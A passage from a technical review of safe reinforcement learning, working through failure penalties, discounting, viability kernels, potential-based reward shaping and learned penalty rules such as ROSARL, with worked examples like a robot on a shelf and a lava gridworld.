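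Each action must have a single, certain outcome. With random outcomes, a policy might fail once in a million runs, and its expected penalty would then be only a millionth of p. *The Oversight Game* (2025) proves a similar result for random policies, but it assumes that every unsafe policy has at least a fixed probability η of a violation. The penalty in its proof grows in proportion to 1/η.

The most important assumption is the limit T_f on the time to failure. Thomas and colleagues also assume such a limit and illustrate it with a car. A driver never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop. At 100 km/h with braking of 8 m/s², that is about 3.5 seconds, so a car that can no longer avoid a wall will hit it within that time. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* instead includes a limit in its definition of viability.

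### Failures that can take arbitrarily long

Many standard models of continuous motion have no such limit. Engineers usually assume *Lipschitz* dynamics, which means roughly that two nearby states move in nearly the same way. In a simplified model of a balancing pole, the lean x changes at the rate x + u, where the motor supplies u between −1 and 1, and the pole fails at a lean of 2. At a lean of exactly 1, full motor force holds the pole still. At a lean of 1 + ε, full force is slightly too weak, and the excess grows as ε × eᵗ. The pole therefore reaches 2 after ln(1/ε) seconds, which is 4.6 seconds for an excess of 0.01 and 13.8 seconds for an excess of a millionth. The time to failure grows without limit as the starting lean gets closer to 1, so T_f does not exist.

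Discounting can make a failure penalty of any size ineffective. Suppose the agent earns 1 per second while it leans beyond 1 and nothing otherwise, with τ = 1 and a failure penalty of 1,000. If the agent leans a millionth beyond 1, it earns almost 1 in total, and discounting reduces the penalty to 0.001. If the penalty is a million, the agent can lean a billionth beyond 1, and the discounted penalty is again 0.001. Staying safe earns 0, so whatever the penalty, the agent does better by leaning beyond 1 by a small enough amount.

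Massiani and colleagues regard this as a defect of the models near the boundary, since no real robot can hold a position to within a billionth. In one common model of walking, a robot can be certain to fall but take infinitely many steps to do so. Yet computations with this and similar models show that any robot that can avoid falling can stop within two steps, and experiments suggest that people can too. Their other example is a landing honeybee, which slows down in a way that, in theory, would keep it from ever reaching the surface. It lands anyway because its legs stick out and touch first.

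A simulation on a grid also restores the limit, because it has only finitely many states. The satellite simulation satisfies the assumption for this reason, even though its equations of motion do not. The required penalty may then depend on the grid. For the balancing pole with τ = 1, an agent that can get ten times closer to the boundary can reduce the penalty's effect to a tenth, so the designer needs a penalty roughly ten times larger.

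Massiani and colleagues present the conflict with Lipschitz dynamics as general, but Thomas's car seems to be an exception. Its motion is smooth, yet a car that only just fails to stop still reaches the wall within its stopping time. The conflict arises when the agent can linger just outside the kernel, which is possible with the pole but not with a braking car.

### A robot on a shelf

In continuous time, the sufficient bound is

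p* = (R_U × τ − V_min) × e^(T_f/τ) − R_U × τ.

Massiani and colleagues work through an example with an exact solution. A robot on a shelf of length L can drive in either direction at speed v or stand still. If it crosses the ledge at x = 0, it falls for T_f seconds and breaks. It receives −1 per second on the shelf, 0 at the far end (x = L), and +1 per second while it falls. This reward combines two of the mistakes from the corridor example, since it penalizes the robot in viable states and rewards it in unviable ones.

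The robot has the strongest reason to fall when it stands at the ledge. If it stays on the shelf, the best it can do is drive to the far end, which takes L/v seconds at a cost of 1 per second. With discounting, its return is

−τ × (1 − e^(−L/(vτ))).

If it drives over the ledge, its return is

τ × (1 − e^(−T_f/τ)) − p × e^(−T_f/τ).

Staying is better if

p > τ × (2 − e^(−L/(vτ))) × e^(T_f/τ) − τ.

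The right-hand side equals p* from the general formula, so the sufficient bound is also the exact threshold here. The formula compares the worst viable state with the best unviable one. On this shelf, those two states lie on either side of the ledge, so the robot actually faces a choice between them.

With L = 1 and v = 0.2, the drive to the far end takes five seconds. If τ = 1 and the fall takes one second, staying returns −0.99 and falling returns 0.63 before the penalty, a difference of about 1.63. The penalty comes a second later and is discounted to 0.37 of its size, so it must exceed 4.4 to make falling worse than staying. If the fall takes three seconds, the difference is only 1.94, but the penalty is discounted to 0.05 of its size and must exceed 39. If the fall takes five seconds, the penalty must exceed about 295.

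The next table keeps the fall at one second and varies how far ahead the robot looks.

| τ (seconds) | Cost of staying | Gain from falling, before the penalty | Weight on the penalty | Required penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00005 | 4,405 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0067 | 59 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 3.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
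| No discounting | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

At the top of the table, where τ = 0.2, the robot can gain only 0.4 in total by falling. It still needs a penalty of 59, because a crash one second away is heavily discounted. When the time to failure, T_f, is much longer than the agent's horizon, τ, the required penalty grows exponentially with the ratio T_f/τ.

As foresight increases, the required penalty falls to a minimum of about 4.2 when τ is near 1.5, and then rises again. A far-sighted robot gives the crash almost its full weight, but it also gives more weight to the negative reward from the five-second drive to safety. Without discounting, staying yields a total reward of −5 and falling yields 1 before the penalty, so staying is better only if the penalty exceeds 6.

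The failure penalty would have to be larger if the robot had nowhere to rest and lost 1 per second on the shelf forever. It would have to be about 12 for τ = 10 and 102 for τ = 100, and it would keep growing with τ, because falling would end the losses.

A designer can't simply pick the value of τ that needs the smallest penalty, because τ also determines which safe policy is best. A robot with a small τ may ignore a valuable goal that takes a long time to reach.

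### Penalising failure early

The designer can also reduce the required penalty by applying it sooner. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one unviable state leads to another, the designer should penalise the first. They see this as a new argument for the engineering advice to "fail fast".

Suppose a sensor at the ledge detects the robot as soon as it drives over, and the designer applies the penalty then instead of when the robot hits the floor. The penalty now counts in full, so its required size drops from 39 to 1.94 for τ = 1 and a three-second fall, and from 59 to 0.4 for τ = 0.2 and a one-second fall. If the designer also ends the episode at the ledge, the robot earns no reward during the fall, and the penalty for the three-second fall only has to exceed 0.99, the loss from staying.

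The designer can apply the penalty after the first unviable state, but a later penalty must be larger. In the corridor with twenty unviable states, a penalty of 1.4 is enough at the first unviable state and 3.5 is enough at the tenth, while a penalty at the bottom of the slope must exceed 11.26.

For the car approaching a wall at 100 km/h, the boundary is the braking distance, about 48 metres from the wall. The car crosses it up to 3.5 seconds before impact. If the agent makes ten decisions per second with a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty applied at the wall counts for as little as a fortieth of the same penalty applied at the boundary. With a discount factor of 0.99, it still counts for about 70%, so there is less to gain from applying it early.

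The penalised state must be unviable. If the designer assumes braking of 6 m/s² when the car can manage 8, the line moves out to 64 metres, and the penalty also covers states from which the car could still stop. This in effect enlarges the failure set. The agent may still be safe, but it will keep more distance than it needs to, which may reduce its return. If the only route to the goal passes through the added states, the agent may be unable to perform the task. The designer should therefore penalise the earliest state that they can detect and know to be unviable.

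*Viability of Future Actions* generalizes this. The penalty can use any non-negative cost whose expected total from a viable state is positive for unsafe policies and zero for safe ones. The simplest cost counts entries into the failure set, but the penalty it needs grows exponentially with the length of the longest path through unviable states. Costs that start earlier on that path can reduce the penalty needed.

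### Reading the viability kernel off the values

A large enough penalty also lets a designer identify the viability kernel from the value function. In continuous time, the zeroth-order condition means every viable state has a higher value than every unviable one, so the kernel is the set of states at or above a cut-off between the two groups. In discrete time, the condition also includes the rewards for staying and leaving, so the penalty may have to be somewhat larger before a simple cut-off works.

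With τ = 1, a one-second fall and a penalty of 10, the lowest value on the shelf is −0.99 and the highest value during the fall is −3.05, so any cut-off between these numbers separates states on the shelf from states during the fall. With a penalty of 5, the highest value during the fall is −1.21, which leaves a much narrower gap.

If no reward in the kernel is negative, the designer can use 0 as the cut-off, because every viable state is worth at least 0 and a large enough penalty pushes every unviable state below 0. If some rewards in the kernel are negative, a cut-off of 0 may exclude viable states. On the shelf, it would leave only the far end, because every other viable state has a negative value. The correct range depends on V_min, which the designer usually doesn't know. For the satellite with negative rewards for speed and thrust, the usable cut-offs at a penalty of 136 lay between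 −4.54 and −4.53. A cut-off of 0 gave a smaller region inside the kernel, and Massiani and colleagues caution that the satellite might not be able to remain in such a region.

In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) choose the reward so that the designer can calculate the cut-off in advance. The agent receives 1 for every step outside the failure set, and failure ends the episode. A viable state is then worth 1/(1 − γ), since the agent can collect the reward forever. If failure takes at most H steps, an unviable state is worth at most (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, these values are 100 and 9.6. No failure penalty is necessary, and a cut-off can still separate the two groups if the learned value function is wrong by as much as 45 in every state. With γ = 0.6 and the same H, the values are 2.5 and 2.485, and the tolerable error is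 less than 0.01.

Learning was still difficult despite the wide margin. Tan and colleagues trained neural networks to balance a pole on a cart, using a cut-off of 50. An ordinary network kept the pole up for an average of 493 steps out of 500. They then tested whether its values could certify safety. A state valued above the cut-off passed only if it was not a failure state and the agent could keep the value from dropping too quickly. States at or below the cut-off passed automatically. Only 48% of the sampled states passed. Restricting the network's output to the range from 0 to 100 raised this to 75%, and the best results overall came from also training it directly to value failure states at 0. An agent whose episodes end on failure sees few such states, so ordinary training does little to teach it their correct value.

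## Shaping that leaves the required penalty unchanged

### A bicycle that rode in circles

A designer can reward progress without raising the required penalty, as long as the agent loses that reward when it loses the progress. The idea grew out of an experiment that went wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. They report, in a passage reproduced in a University of Toronto lecture, that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

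Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it drives in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, each lap brings it 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back, so it earns 40 per lap.

A year later, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traced several such failures to the form of the added reward and proposed another form. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in it:

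F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

This is *potential-based shaping*. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal, so that the agent loses roughly as much reward by riding away as it gained by riding closer. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of walking humanoid robots, contrasts this with direct shaping, where the agent receives Φ itself as reward at each step and so keeps collecting reward for as long as it stays in a good position.

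### Why the added rewards cancel

Take a run that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and then ends. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γ^TΦ(s_T) − γ^(T−1)Φ(s_(T−1))).

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is 0 in every state where a run can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The total is the same in a task that never ends, as long as Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, because the first term goes to 0. Shaping therefore shifts the returns of all policies starting from the same state by the same constant. The exact threshold depends only on differences between those returns, so it doesn't change.

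In the corridor, a reward of 0.2 in each of the five unviable states raised the penalty threshold from none to 0.73. Suppose instead that the shaping uses a potential Φ that is 0 at the fork, rises by 0.2 with each step down the slope to reach 1 in the last unviable state, and is 0 at the bottom. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards on the way down are 0.18, 0.16, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10, which add up to 0.59 after discounting. The last step into failure gives a shaping reward of −1, or −0.59 after discounting. This cancels the earlier shaping rewards, so the sparse reward still needs no penalty.

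Shaping changes the value function even though it leaves the optimal policies the same. The shaped value of a state is its original value minus Φ, so applying a cut-off to the shaped values can misidentify the viability kernel. For example, a viable state worth 2 with a potential of 10 has a shaped value of −8, below that of an unviable state worth −3 with a potential of 0. The designer has to add Φ back before applying the cut-off. The sufficient bound p* can also change, because its formula uses the highest and lowest rewards and values. Calculating p* from the unshaped reward is simplest, since a penalty that works without shaping also works with it.

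*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other transformation of this kind is certain to preserve the optimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task. Multiplying the rewards multiplies the threshold by the same number, so a designer who makes the task reward ten times larger must also make the failure penalty ten times larger.

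### Potential left over at a failure state

The cancellation depends on the potential being 0 where the run ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a nonzero potential there can make an agent choose a worse ending. In the example, an agent in a state with potential 0 can end its run in one of two ways. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the return is 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent chooses the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.10.

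The same thing happens when one of the endings is a failure. In the corridor with the sparse reward, the safe route ends at step 10 and the failing route at step 6. Leaving out the −Φ(fork) that both share, their returns are

safe: γ¹⁰ × (1 + Φ(goal)),

failing: γ⁶ × (Φ(failure) − p).

The safe route is better if

p > Φ(failure) − γ⁴ × (1 + Φ(goal)).

A positive potential at the failure state counteracts the penalty by giving the agent extra reward at the same moment. The table gives the exact threshold for several choices of potential, with γ = 0.9.

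| Φ(failure) | Φ(goal) | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none needed |
| 5 | 0 | 4.34 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.06 |
| 0 | −5 | 2.62 |
| −5 | 0 | none needed |

The mistake in the second row is easy to make, because a designer may remember to set the potential to 0 at the goal but let a formula based on position or speed set it everywhere else, including in the failure set. The last row shows the opposite case, where the leftover potential acts as an extra penalty of 5. A failure penalty p has the same effect as a leftover potential of −p.

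The third row shows that giving all endings the same potential is not enough when there is discounting, because an agent that fails sooner receives the refund sooner. Grześ finds that a shared potential is harmless without discounting if every run reaches one of the endings.

He also rejects his earlier remedy, which was to give no shaping reward on the final step. In the corridor, this would remove the loss of 1 at the bottom of the slope and let the agent keep the 0.59 it had collected, so the final step has to include the loss.

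The rule also applies to time limits. If training cuts a run off after a fixed number of steps, the state where it stops counts as an ending and needs a potential of 0 for that run, although the same state can keep its usual potential in other runs. Otherwise the agent can gain by reaching a state with a high potential just as time runs out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the theory, adds that a potential learned from data won't necessarily be 0 at the end of a run, so the designer has to set it to 0 there.

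### When a bonus for staying alive helps

A bonus for every step survived looks similar to shaping with a constant potential, but it can move the threshold in either direction.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding b to every reward is the same as using a potential of −b/(1 − γ) in every state. When a run ends, proper potential-based shaping gives the agent a final reward of b/(1 − γ), which is what the bonus would have been worth if it had continued forever. An ordinary bonus for staying alive stops without this final reward. This leaves a potential of −b/(1 − γ) at each ending, which penalises success as well as failure.

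If the safe run ends at step m and the failing run at step n, the bonus lowers the exact threshold by

b × (1 − γ^(m−n)) / (1 − γ).

In the corridor, m is 10 and n is 6, so the threshold falls by 3.44 for each unit of bonus. With a reward of 0.2 in the five unviable states, a bonus of about 0.21 removes the need for a penalty.

The expression is negative when the safe run is shorter. On the slope with twenty unviable states, the agent fails at step 21, long after it could have reached the goal, so the sparse reward alone needs no penalty. Adding a bonus of 0.2 for every step alive, in viable and unviable states alike, gives the case that needed a penalty above 1.19. Without that penalty, the agent would learn to delay failure instead of avoiding it, even though the bonus was meant to keep it alive.

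In a task such as balancing a pole, a safe run can continue forever, so the bonus always lowers the threshold by b/(1 − γ). In a task with a goal, the designer can get the same effect by giving the agent an extra reward of b/(1 − γ) on success, as if it kept receiving the bonus. The bonus is then equivalent to a failure penalty of b/(1 − γ), however long either route takes. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.2 is equivalent to a penalty of 2.

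### Flawed rewards and unfinished learning

Potential-based shaping, like any policy-invariant shaping, doesn't fix a base reward that already encourages failure. The corridor with a reward of 0.2 in each unviable state still needs a penalty above 0.73.

The guarantee also applies only to optimal policies, and a real training run may stop well before it finds one. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, throughout training, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates equal Φ. The two learners also behave identically under common ways of choosing actions, such as usually taking the action with the highest estimate and otherwise taking a random one. Bahrpeyma cautions that this result applies to learners that store a separate estimate for each state and action, and may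 not hold for neural networks.

A high potential in an unviable state is therefore like a high initial estimate of its value. The agent will tend to go there early in training, and it must fail, perhaps many times, before the estimate falls. The final policy may be safe, but the failures during training still matter if the agent is trained on a real machine.

Müller and Kudenko examined how much the initial estimates matter on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. They used the optimal value function as the potential, so every optimal action had a shaped reward of 0 and every other action had a negative one. With this same shaping, the agent quickly learned the shortest path when the initial estimates were 0.01, but had not learned it after 100,000 steps when they were −1 or 1.

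Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except those that end an episode. This changes the shaped reward on each ordinary step by b, which the designer chooses to offset the task's step reward and the initial estimates. In a version of the grid where each step gave a reward of −1, only the matching b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, and not in every run. Some runs got stuck moving back and forth into a state where the time limit had once ended an episode.

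The reason is that any step that ends the episode earns an extra reward of 20, because the constant is −20 when γ = 0.95 and b = 1. This does not change which policy is best in the long run, but an agent that has just begun to learn receives the 20 immediately and has no accurate estimates to compare it with.

This side effect can favour failure too. Müller and Kudenko trained a neural network to balance a pole on a cart, with a reward of 1 for each step and an episode that ended if the pole fell or the cart left the track. Their potential rewarded a small pole angle. With b at 0 or below, the shaping made learning faster and more reliable. With b above 0, the agent's performance stayed close to zero, although the optimal policy was still to keep the pole up. With γ = 0.99, a b of 1 adds 100 to the reward for letting the pole fall. They warn that added rewards of this kind can make an agent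 concentrate on ending its episodes. That would explain the result, but they did not test the explanation separately. In theory, no failure penalty is needed here, but cancelling the added reward when the pole falls would take a penalty of about 100.

Potentials that change gradually cause a smaller problem. Because of discounting, a positive potential has to rise by more than Φ(state) × (1 − γ)/γ in one step before the shaping reward becomes positive. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1, an agent that raises the potential by less than 0.11 gets a negative shaping reward even though it made progress.

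### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to revise a potential as training goes on, for instance because the agent's own estimates have improved. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if the shaping reward is

γΦ_(k+1)(next state) − Φ_k(state),

where Φ_k is the version in use at step k. The agent arrives in a state and leaves it under the same version, so the two terms match. The total is again minus the first potential, as long as the potential at each ending is fixed at 0.

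Modern training programs store past steps and reuse them later, which can easily break this pairing. Suppose a state had a potential of 3 when the agent passed through it, and an update has since raised it to 5. If the program recalculates only the reward for arriving there, the agent gains 5 (before discounting) on arrival and loses 3 on departure. Bahrpeyma concludes that the proof no longer applies to such a run. Recalculating both terms with the current potential avoids the mismatch, but the reward then changes slightly after each update. The theory does not establish whether a neural network will converge under these conditions.

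Some newer guarantees are approximate. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues for potentials that depend on the agent's entire experience. If such a potential is bounded and only increases during training, the shaped policy's return eventually comes within any chosen distance ε of the best possible. A policy that fails can still be within ε of the best if the penalty is just above the exact threshold. To rule this out in the corridor, the penalty must exceed the threshold by at least ε/0.9⁶. For ε = 0.1, this margin is 0.19, compared with 0.91 on the slope with twenty unviable states, where the penalty comes later.

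### Advice and exploration bonuses

Saying which actions are good is often easier than writing down a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore proposed in 2015 that a program learn a potential from arbitrary advice during training. They claimed that this would preserve the optimal policy if the potential started at 0. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found an error in the proof.

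The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so shaping shifts the values of two actions in the same state by different amounts, which can change their ranking. The agent can correct for this by adding the current potential back before it chooses an action, but the original method added back only the initial potential, which was 0. Once the agent has fully learned the potential, the shaping reward equals the advice on average, just as if the designer had added the advice directly to the reward. If the advice were worth 0.2 for each move in the five unviable states of the corridor, the threshold would again be 0.73.

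Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four cells, with advice that rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. The agent did not learn the shortest path, even with more random exploration. With the missing correction, it learned the path, but when the advice was good, the agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than it would have without any advice.

Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns separate values for the task and for the advice, combines them when it chooses an action, and steadily reduces the weight on the advice to zero. With PIES, good advice sped up learning on a larger grid and in pole balancing, and bad advice on the small grid did no lasting harm. However, Behboudian and colleagues made the weight fall faster for bad advice than for good, and a designer won't always know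 in advance whether the advice is good. Until the weight reaches zero, bad advice can still lead the agent into failure.

Exploration bonuses raise a similar problem because they reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which in a dangerous environment may include unviable ones. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, agents with such a bonus tend to seek out risky situations, a habit that researchers call "dancing with skulls".

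*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts intrinsic motivation bonuses into potential-based form. The agent receives the bonuses during the episode and loses all of them, adjusted for discounting, at the last step. In two small test environments, including a cliff-walking task, this kept the agent from settling on a worse policy.

The adjustment becomes a problem in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step requires deducting about 23,000 a thousand steps later. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, report that an agent trained this way in Montezuma's Revenge never scored a point. Taking each bonus back one step later worked better, but not as well as leaving the bonus uncorrected. They also tried a version of PIES that reduced the bonus itself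 to zero halfway through training. The agent's score dropped as the bonus approached zero and did not recover.

Their own method, ADOPS, does not require the bonuses to cancel. It uses the agent's estimates of how much each action is worth with and without the bonus. ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep an inferior action from looking as good as the current policy, and raises it where a good action would otherwise look worse. The total bonus can then depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping does not allow. The proof that the optimal policies stay the same assumes accurate estimates and a training method that settles only on stable policies, roughly those that no change to a single action would clearly improve.

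All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the uncorrected bonus over 20 runs each. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038) only for a version that introduced the correction gradually because the agent's estimates are poor early in training. These scores measure points in the game and don't show whether the agent avoided failures. If an agent has rarely seen a failure, it may overestimate the value of the action that leads to it, and ADOPS would then leave the bonus for that action in place.

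## Choosing and learning the penalty in practice

Even when the shaping is harmless, the designer still has to choose a failure penalty, usually without knowing the quantities in the formula for p*. A very large penalty may slow learning or lead the agent to stop attempting the task, even though all penalties above p* work equally well once the agent has finished learning.

Geraud Nangue Tasse and several co-workers have tried to let the agent find a suitable penalty itself. They introduced the idea in *ROSARL* (2023), short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning". Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis, *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (2024), revised the theory. The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), centres on a simple learning rule.

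### A penalty based on the size of the environment

The theory assumes that rewards are not discounted and that every run ends at a safe goal or in failure. Outcomes may be random, so a "safe" policy is one with the lowest possible probability of failure, which may be above zero. The *Minmax penalty* is the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policies safe for every task in the environment whose rewards lie between R_min and R_max. It must be large enough for the task that needs the largest penalty, whereas the exact threshold applies to a single reward function.

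Two properties of the environment determine its size. The *diameter* D is the longest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. The *controllability* C is the smallest chance of reaching a safe goal, over all starting states and all policies that have any chance of doing so. If every action has a certain outcome, C is 1. The thesis sets the reward for failing at (R_min − R_max) × D / C, which corresponds to a penalty of

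p = (R_max − R_min) × D / C.

Like the cruder bound from Thomas and colleagues, this compares a failing agent that always earns the highest reward with a safe one that always earns the lowest. Over at most D steps, the agent can gain no more than (R_max − R_min) × D by failing. Dividing by C is meant to allow for chance. (The reasoning needs 0 to lie between R_min and R_max. If every step costs exactly 1, the formula gives a penalty of 0, although an agent can save steps by failing early.)

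Nangue Tasse illustrates the problem with four states in a row: a failure state, the start, a middle state and the goal. Each step subtracts 1 from the agent's return. If moves always succeed, reaching the goal subtracts 2, while failing at once subtracts only the failure penalty, so the penalty must exceed 2. The formula also gives 2. Now suppose a move from the start goes the wrong way 40% of the time, and the agent gets stuck in the middle state for another step 40% of the time. The exact threshold rises to 2.67, because the agent can expect to spend longer in the middle state. The formula gives 1 × 2 / 0.4 = 5, which is sufficient.

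Dividing by C does not always allow enough for chance, however. In the same row of states, let moves from the start go the wrong way 49% of the time and let moves from the middle always work. Suppose the designer charges the agent 1 for reaching the middle when it was aiming for the goal, and nothing for any other step. Aiming for the goal then fails 49% of the time and costs 1 otherwise. Aiming for the failure state fails 51% of the time and costs nothing otherwise. The agent aims for the goal only if

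0.51 + 0.49p < 0.51p, which means p > 25.5.

The formula gives 1.51 / 0.49 ≈ 3.1, a penalty so small that the optimal policy is to aim for the failure state. The penalty needed depends on how much the agent can reduce its chance of failure, which here is only 2 percentage points. The proof in the 2023 version of *ROSARL* works only if C is no larger than this reduction. With C = 0.02, the formula would give 75.5, which is more than enough. The thesis instead defines C as a policy's chance of success, so the guarantee fails in cases like this one.

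The formula also leaves out discounting. For the corridor with a reward of 0.2 in each of twenty unviable states, D is 21 and the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 21. This is enough for γ = 0.9, where the exact threshold is 11.26, but not for γ = 0.6, where the threshold is about 13,400.

### Do milder penalties always fail?

The 2023 version of *ROSARL* presented the formula as the exact penalty. According to its main theorem, any penalty larger than the formula's would make the optimal policy safe for all task rewards, and any smaller one would make it unsafe for all task rewards.

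The second half is wrong as worded. In the lava gridworld, one of the test environments, an agent moves around 11 positions, one of which is the goal and one of which is lava. It receives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. If its moves always work, the thesis gives D = 9 and C = 1, so the formula requires a penalty of (1 + 0.1) × 9 = 9.9. But the agent can reach the goal from any of the other nine positions in at most nine steps, for a return of at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while walking into the lava returns at most 0 even without a penalty. The best policy is therefore safe with any smaller penalty, or none.

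The claim has since been withdrawn. *ROSARL*, a 2024 workshop poster by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, already describes the formula as one of two bounds on the Minmax penalty. The thesis says only that for a penalty below the Minmax penalty, some task has an unsafe optimal policy. A designer with one task may therefore need a much smaller penalty than the formula gives, as the lava example shows.

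### Estimating the penalty during training

Calculating D and C exactly is infeasible for most problems. The thesis's method evaluates every policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. The lava gridworld has four moves and nine positions where a choice matters, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 policies, and each extra position multiplies that number by four. Finding D is a version of the longest-path problem, for which no efficient general method is known.

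The practical rule avoids both quantities. If an agent could collect R_max for D steps, the state it started from would be worth about D × R_max, and the worst state would be worth about D × R_min. The difference between the highest and lowest state values can therefore stand in for (R_max − R_min) × D. Most learning algorithms estimate state values anyway. After each step, the program updates four records: the lowest and highest reward so far, and the lowest and highest value so far. Whenever the agent fails, the program replaces its reward with

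lowest value − highest value.

The rest of the learning algorithm is unchanged, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues emphasise that the rule adds no settings for the designer to tune. The rule leaves out C because, they argue, a more random environment already lowers the value estimates and so raises the penalty.

The corridor with a reward of 1 in each of five unviable states shows how the estimate can grow. The exact threshold there is 6.28. Suppose the agent relearns all its values each time the penalty changes.

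| Round | Penalty | Value that changes the record | Next penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first unviable state: 4.10 − 0.59 × 1 = 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 3.50 | last unviable state: 1 − 0.9 × 3.50 = −2.15 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.66 | last unviable state: 1 − 0.9 × 5.66 = −4.09 | 7.60 |

After three rounds, the penalty exceeds the threshold and the agent takes the safe route. But it learned this by failing, and in a real corridor each failure would have required a new robot.

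The records can only move outwards, so the penalty never shrinks. This is useful as long as the estimates are sound. But an untrained neural network can produce a wildly wrong value for some state, and that one estimate then limits how small the penalty can be for the rest of training.

### The lava gridworld and Safety Gym

Nangue Tasse tested the rule in the lava gridworld with slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. A slip replaces the agent's chosen move with a random one. The learner kept a table of action values and explored by choosing a random action 10% of the time. The results are averages over 70 runs with different random seeds.

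Without slips, the agent settled on a penalty of 1.1, about a ninth of the 9.9 from the formula. The 1.1 matches the rule because rewards ranged from −0.1 to 1. The agent learned to take the short route to the goal, past the lava. With slips, the learned penalty was larger and the agent took the longer route around the other side of a wall. It still failed more often as slips became more frequent. Some failures were unavoidable because it started next to the lava.

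The success without slips is weak evidence for the rule, since the task needed no penalty in that case. The tests with slips are more informative. In earlier runs on the same grid, *ROSARL* compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones lengthened training, while the learned penalty gave a good balance between safety and training time.

The other tests used Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. In one custom task, a small robot had to drive around a pillar to a goal, and hitting the pillar ended the episode. The robot learned with TRPO, a standard method for continuous actions that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Nangue Tasse added random noise to the robot's actions at five levels, with ten runs each. With the learned penalty, the robot took wider paths as the noise increased. At the three highest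 levels, where it could not reach the goal safely, it prioritized avoiding the pillar.

Many designers would want that last behaviour, but the theory does not cover it. Under the thesis's definitions, a policy that wanders forever without reaching a goal is neither safe nor optimal. In the experiment the robot could wait, because each episode ended after 1,000 steps.

A harder task, PointGoal1-Hard, had several hazards scattered over a plane and a goal that moved each time the robot reached it. An episode ended when the robot entered a hazard. *ROSARL* compared TRPO with the learned penalty against ordinary TRPO and two constrained methods, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, whose limit on hazard entries was zero. The three comparison methods earned high returns but failed relatively often. Their episodes were short, which suggests that the robot rushed for reward and then entered a hazard. The learned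 penalty sharply reduced failures but also lowered the return, partly because the reward favoured driving straight towards the goal.

This is a good result for a rule with nothing to tune, but it is weaker evidence about constrained methods in general. The original benchmark lets the robot continue after entering a hazard, and according to the poster, researchers usually run constrained methods with a loose limit, such as 25. A limit of zero in an environment that stops at the first mistake is a different problem, and the constrained methods might need different settings for it.

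*ROSARL* lists two further restrictions. The method applies only where failure ends the run, and it treats all failures as equally bad, so a robot would be as careful to avoid hitting a vase as to avoid hitting a baby. The paper suggests multiplying the penalty by a weight for each kind of failure, but then the designer would again have to choose numbers.

### What an oversized penalty does to a learner

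An agent estimates returns from a limited number of attempts, and rare large penalties make those estimates noisy. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of its attempts. With a penalty of 10, one attempt is enough to estimate the penalty's average contribution to the return with a standard error of about 1. With a penalty of 1,000, the same precision takes about 9,900 attempts. If two routes differ by 1 in the reward they earn, the agent with the larger penalty needs thousands of attempts to detect the difference.

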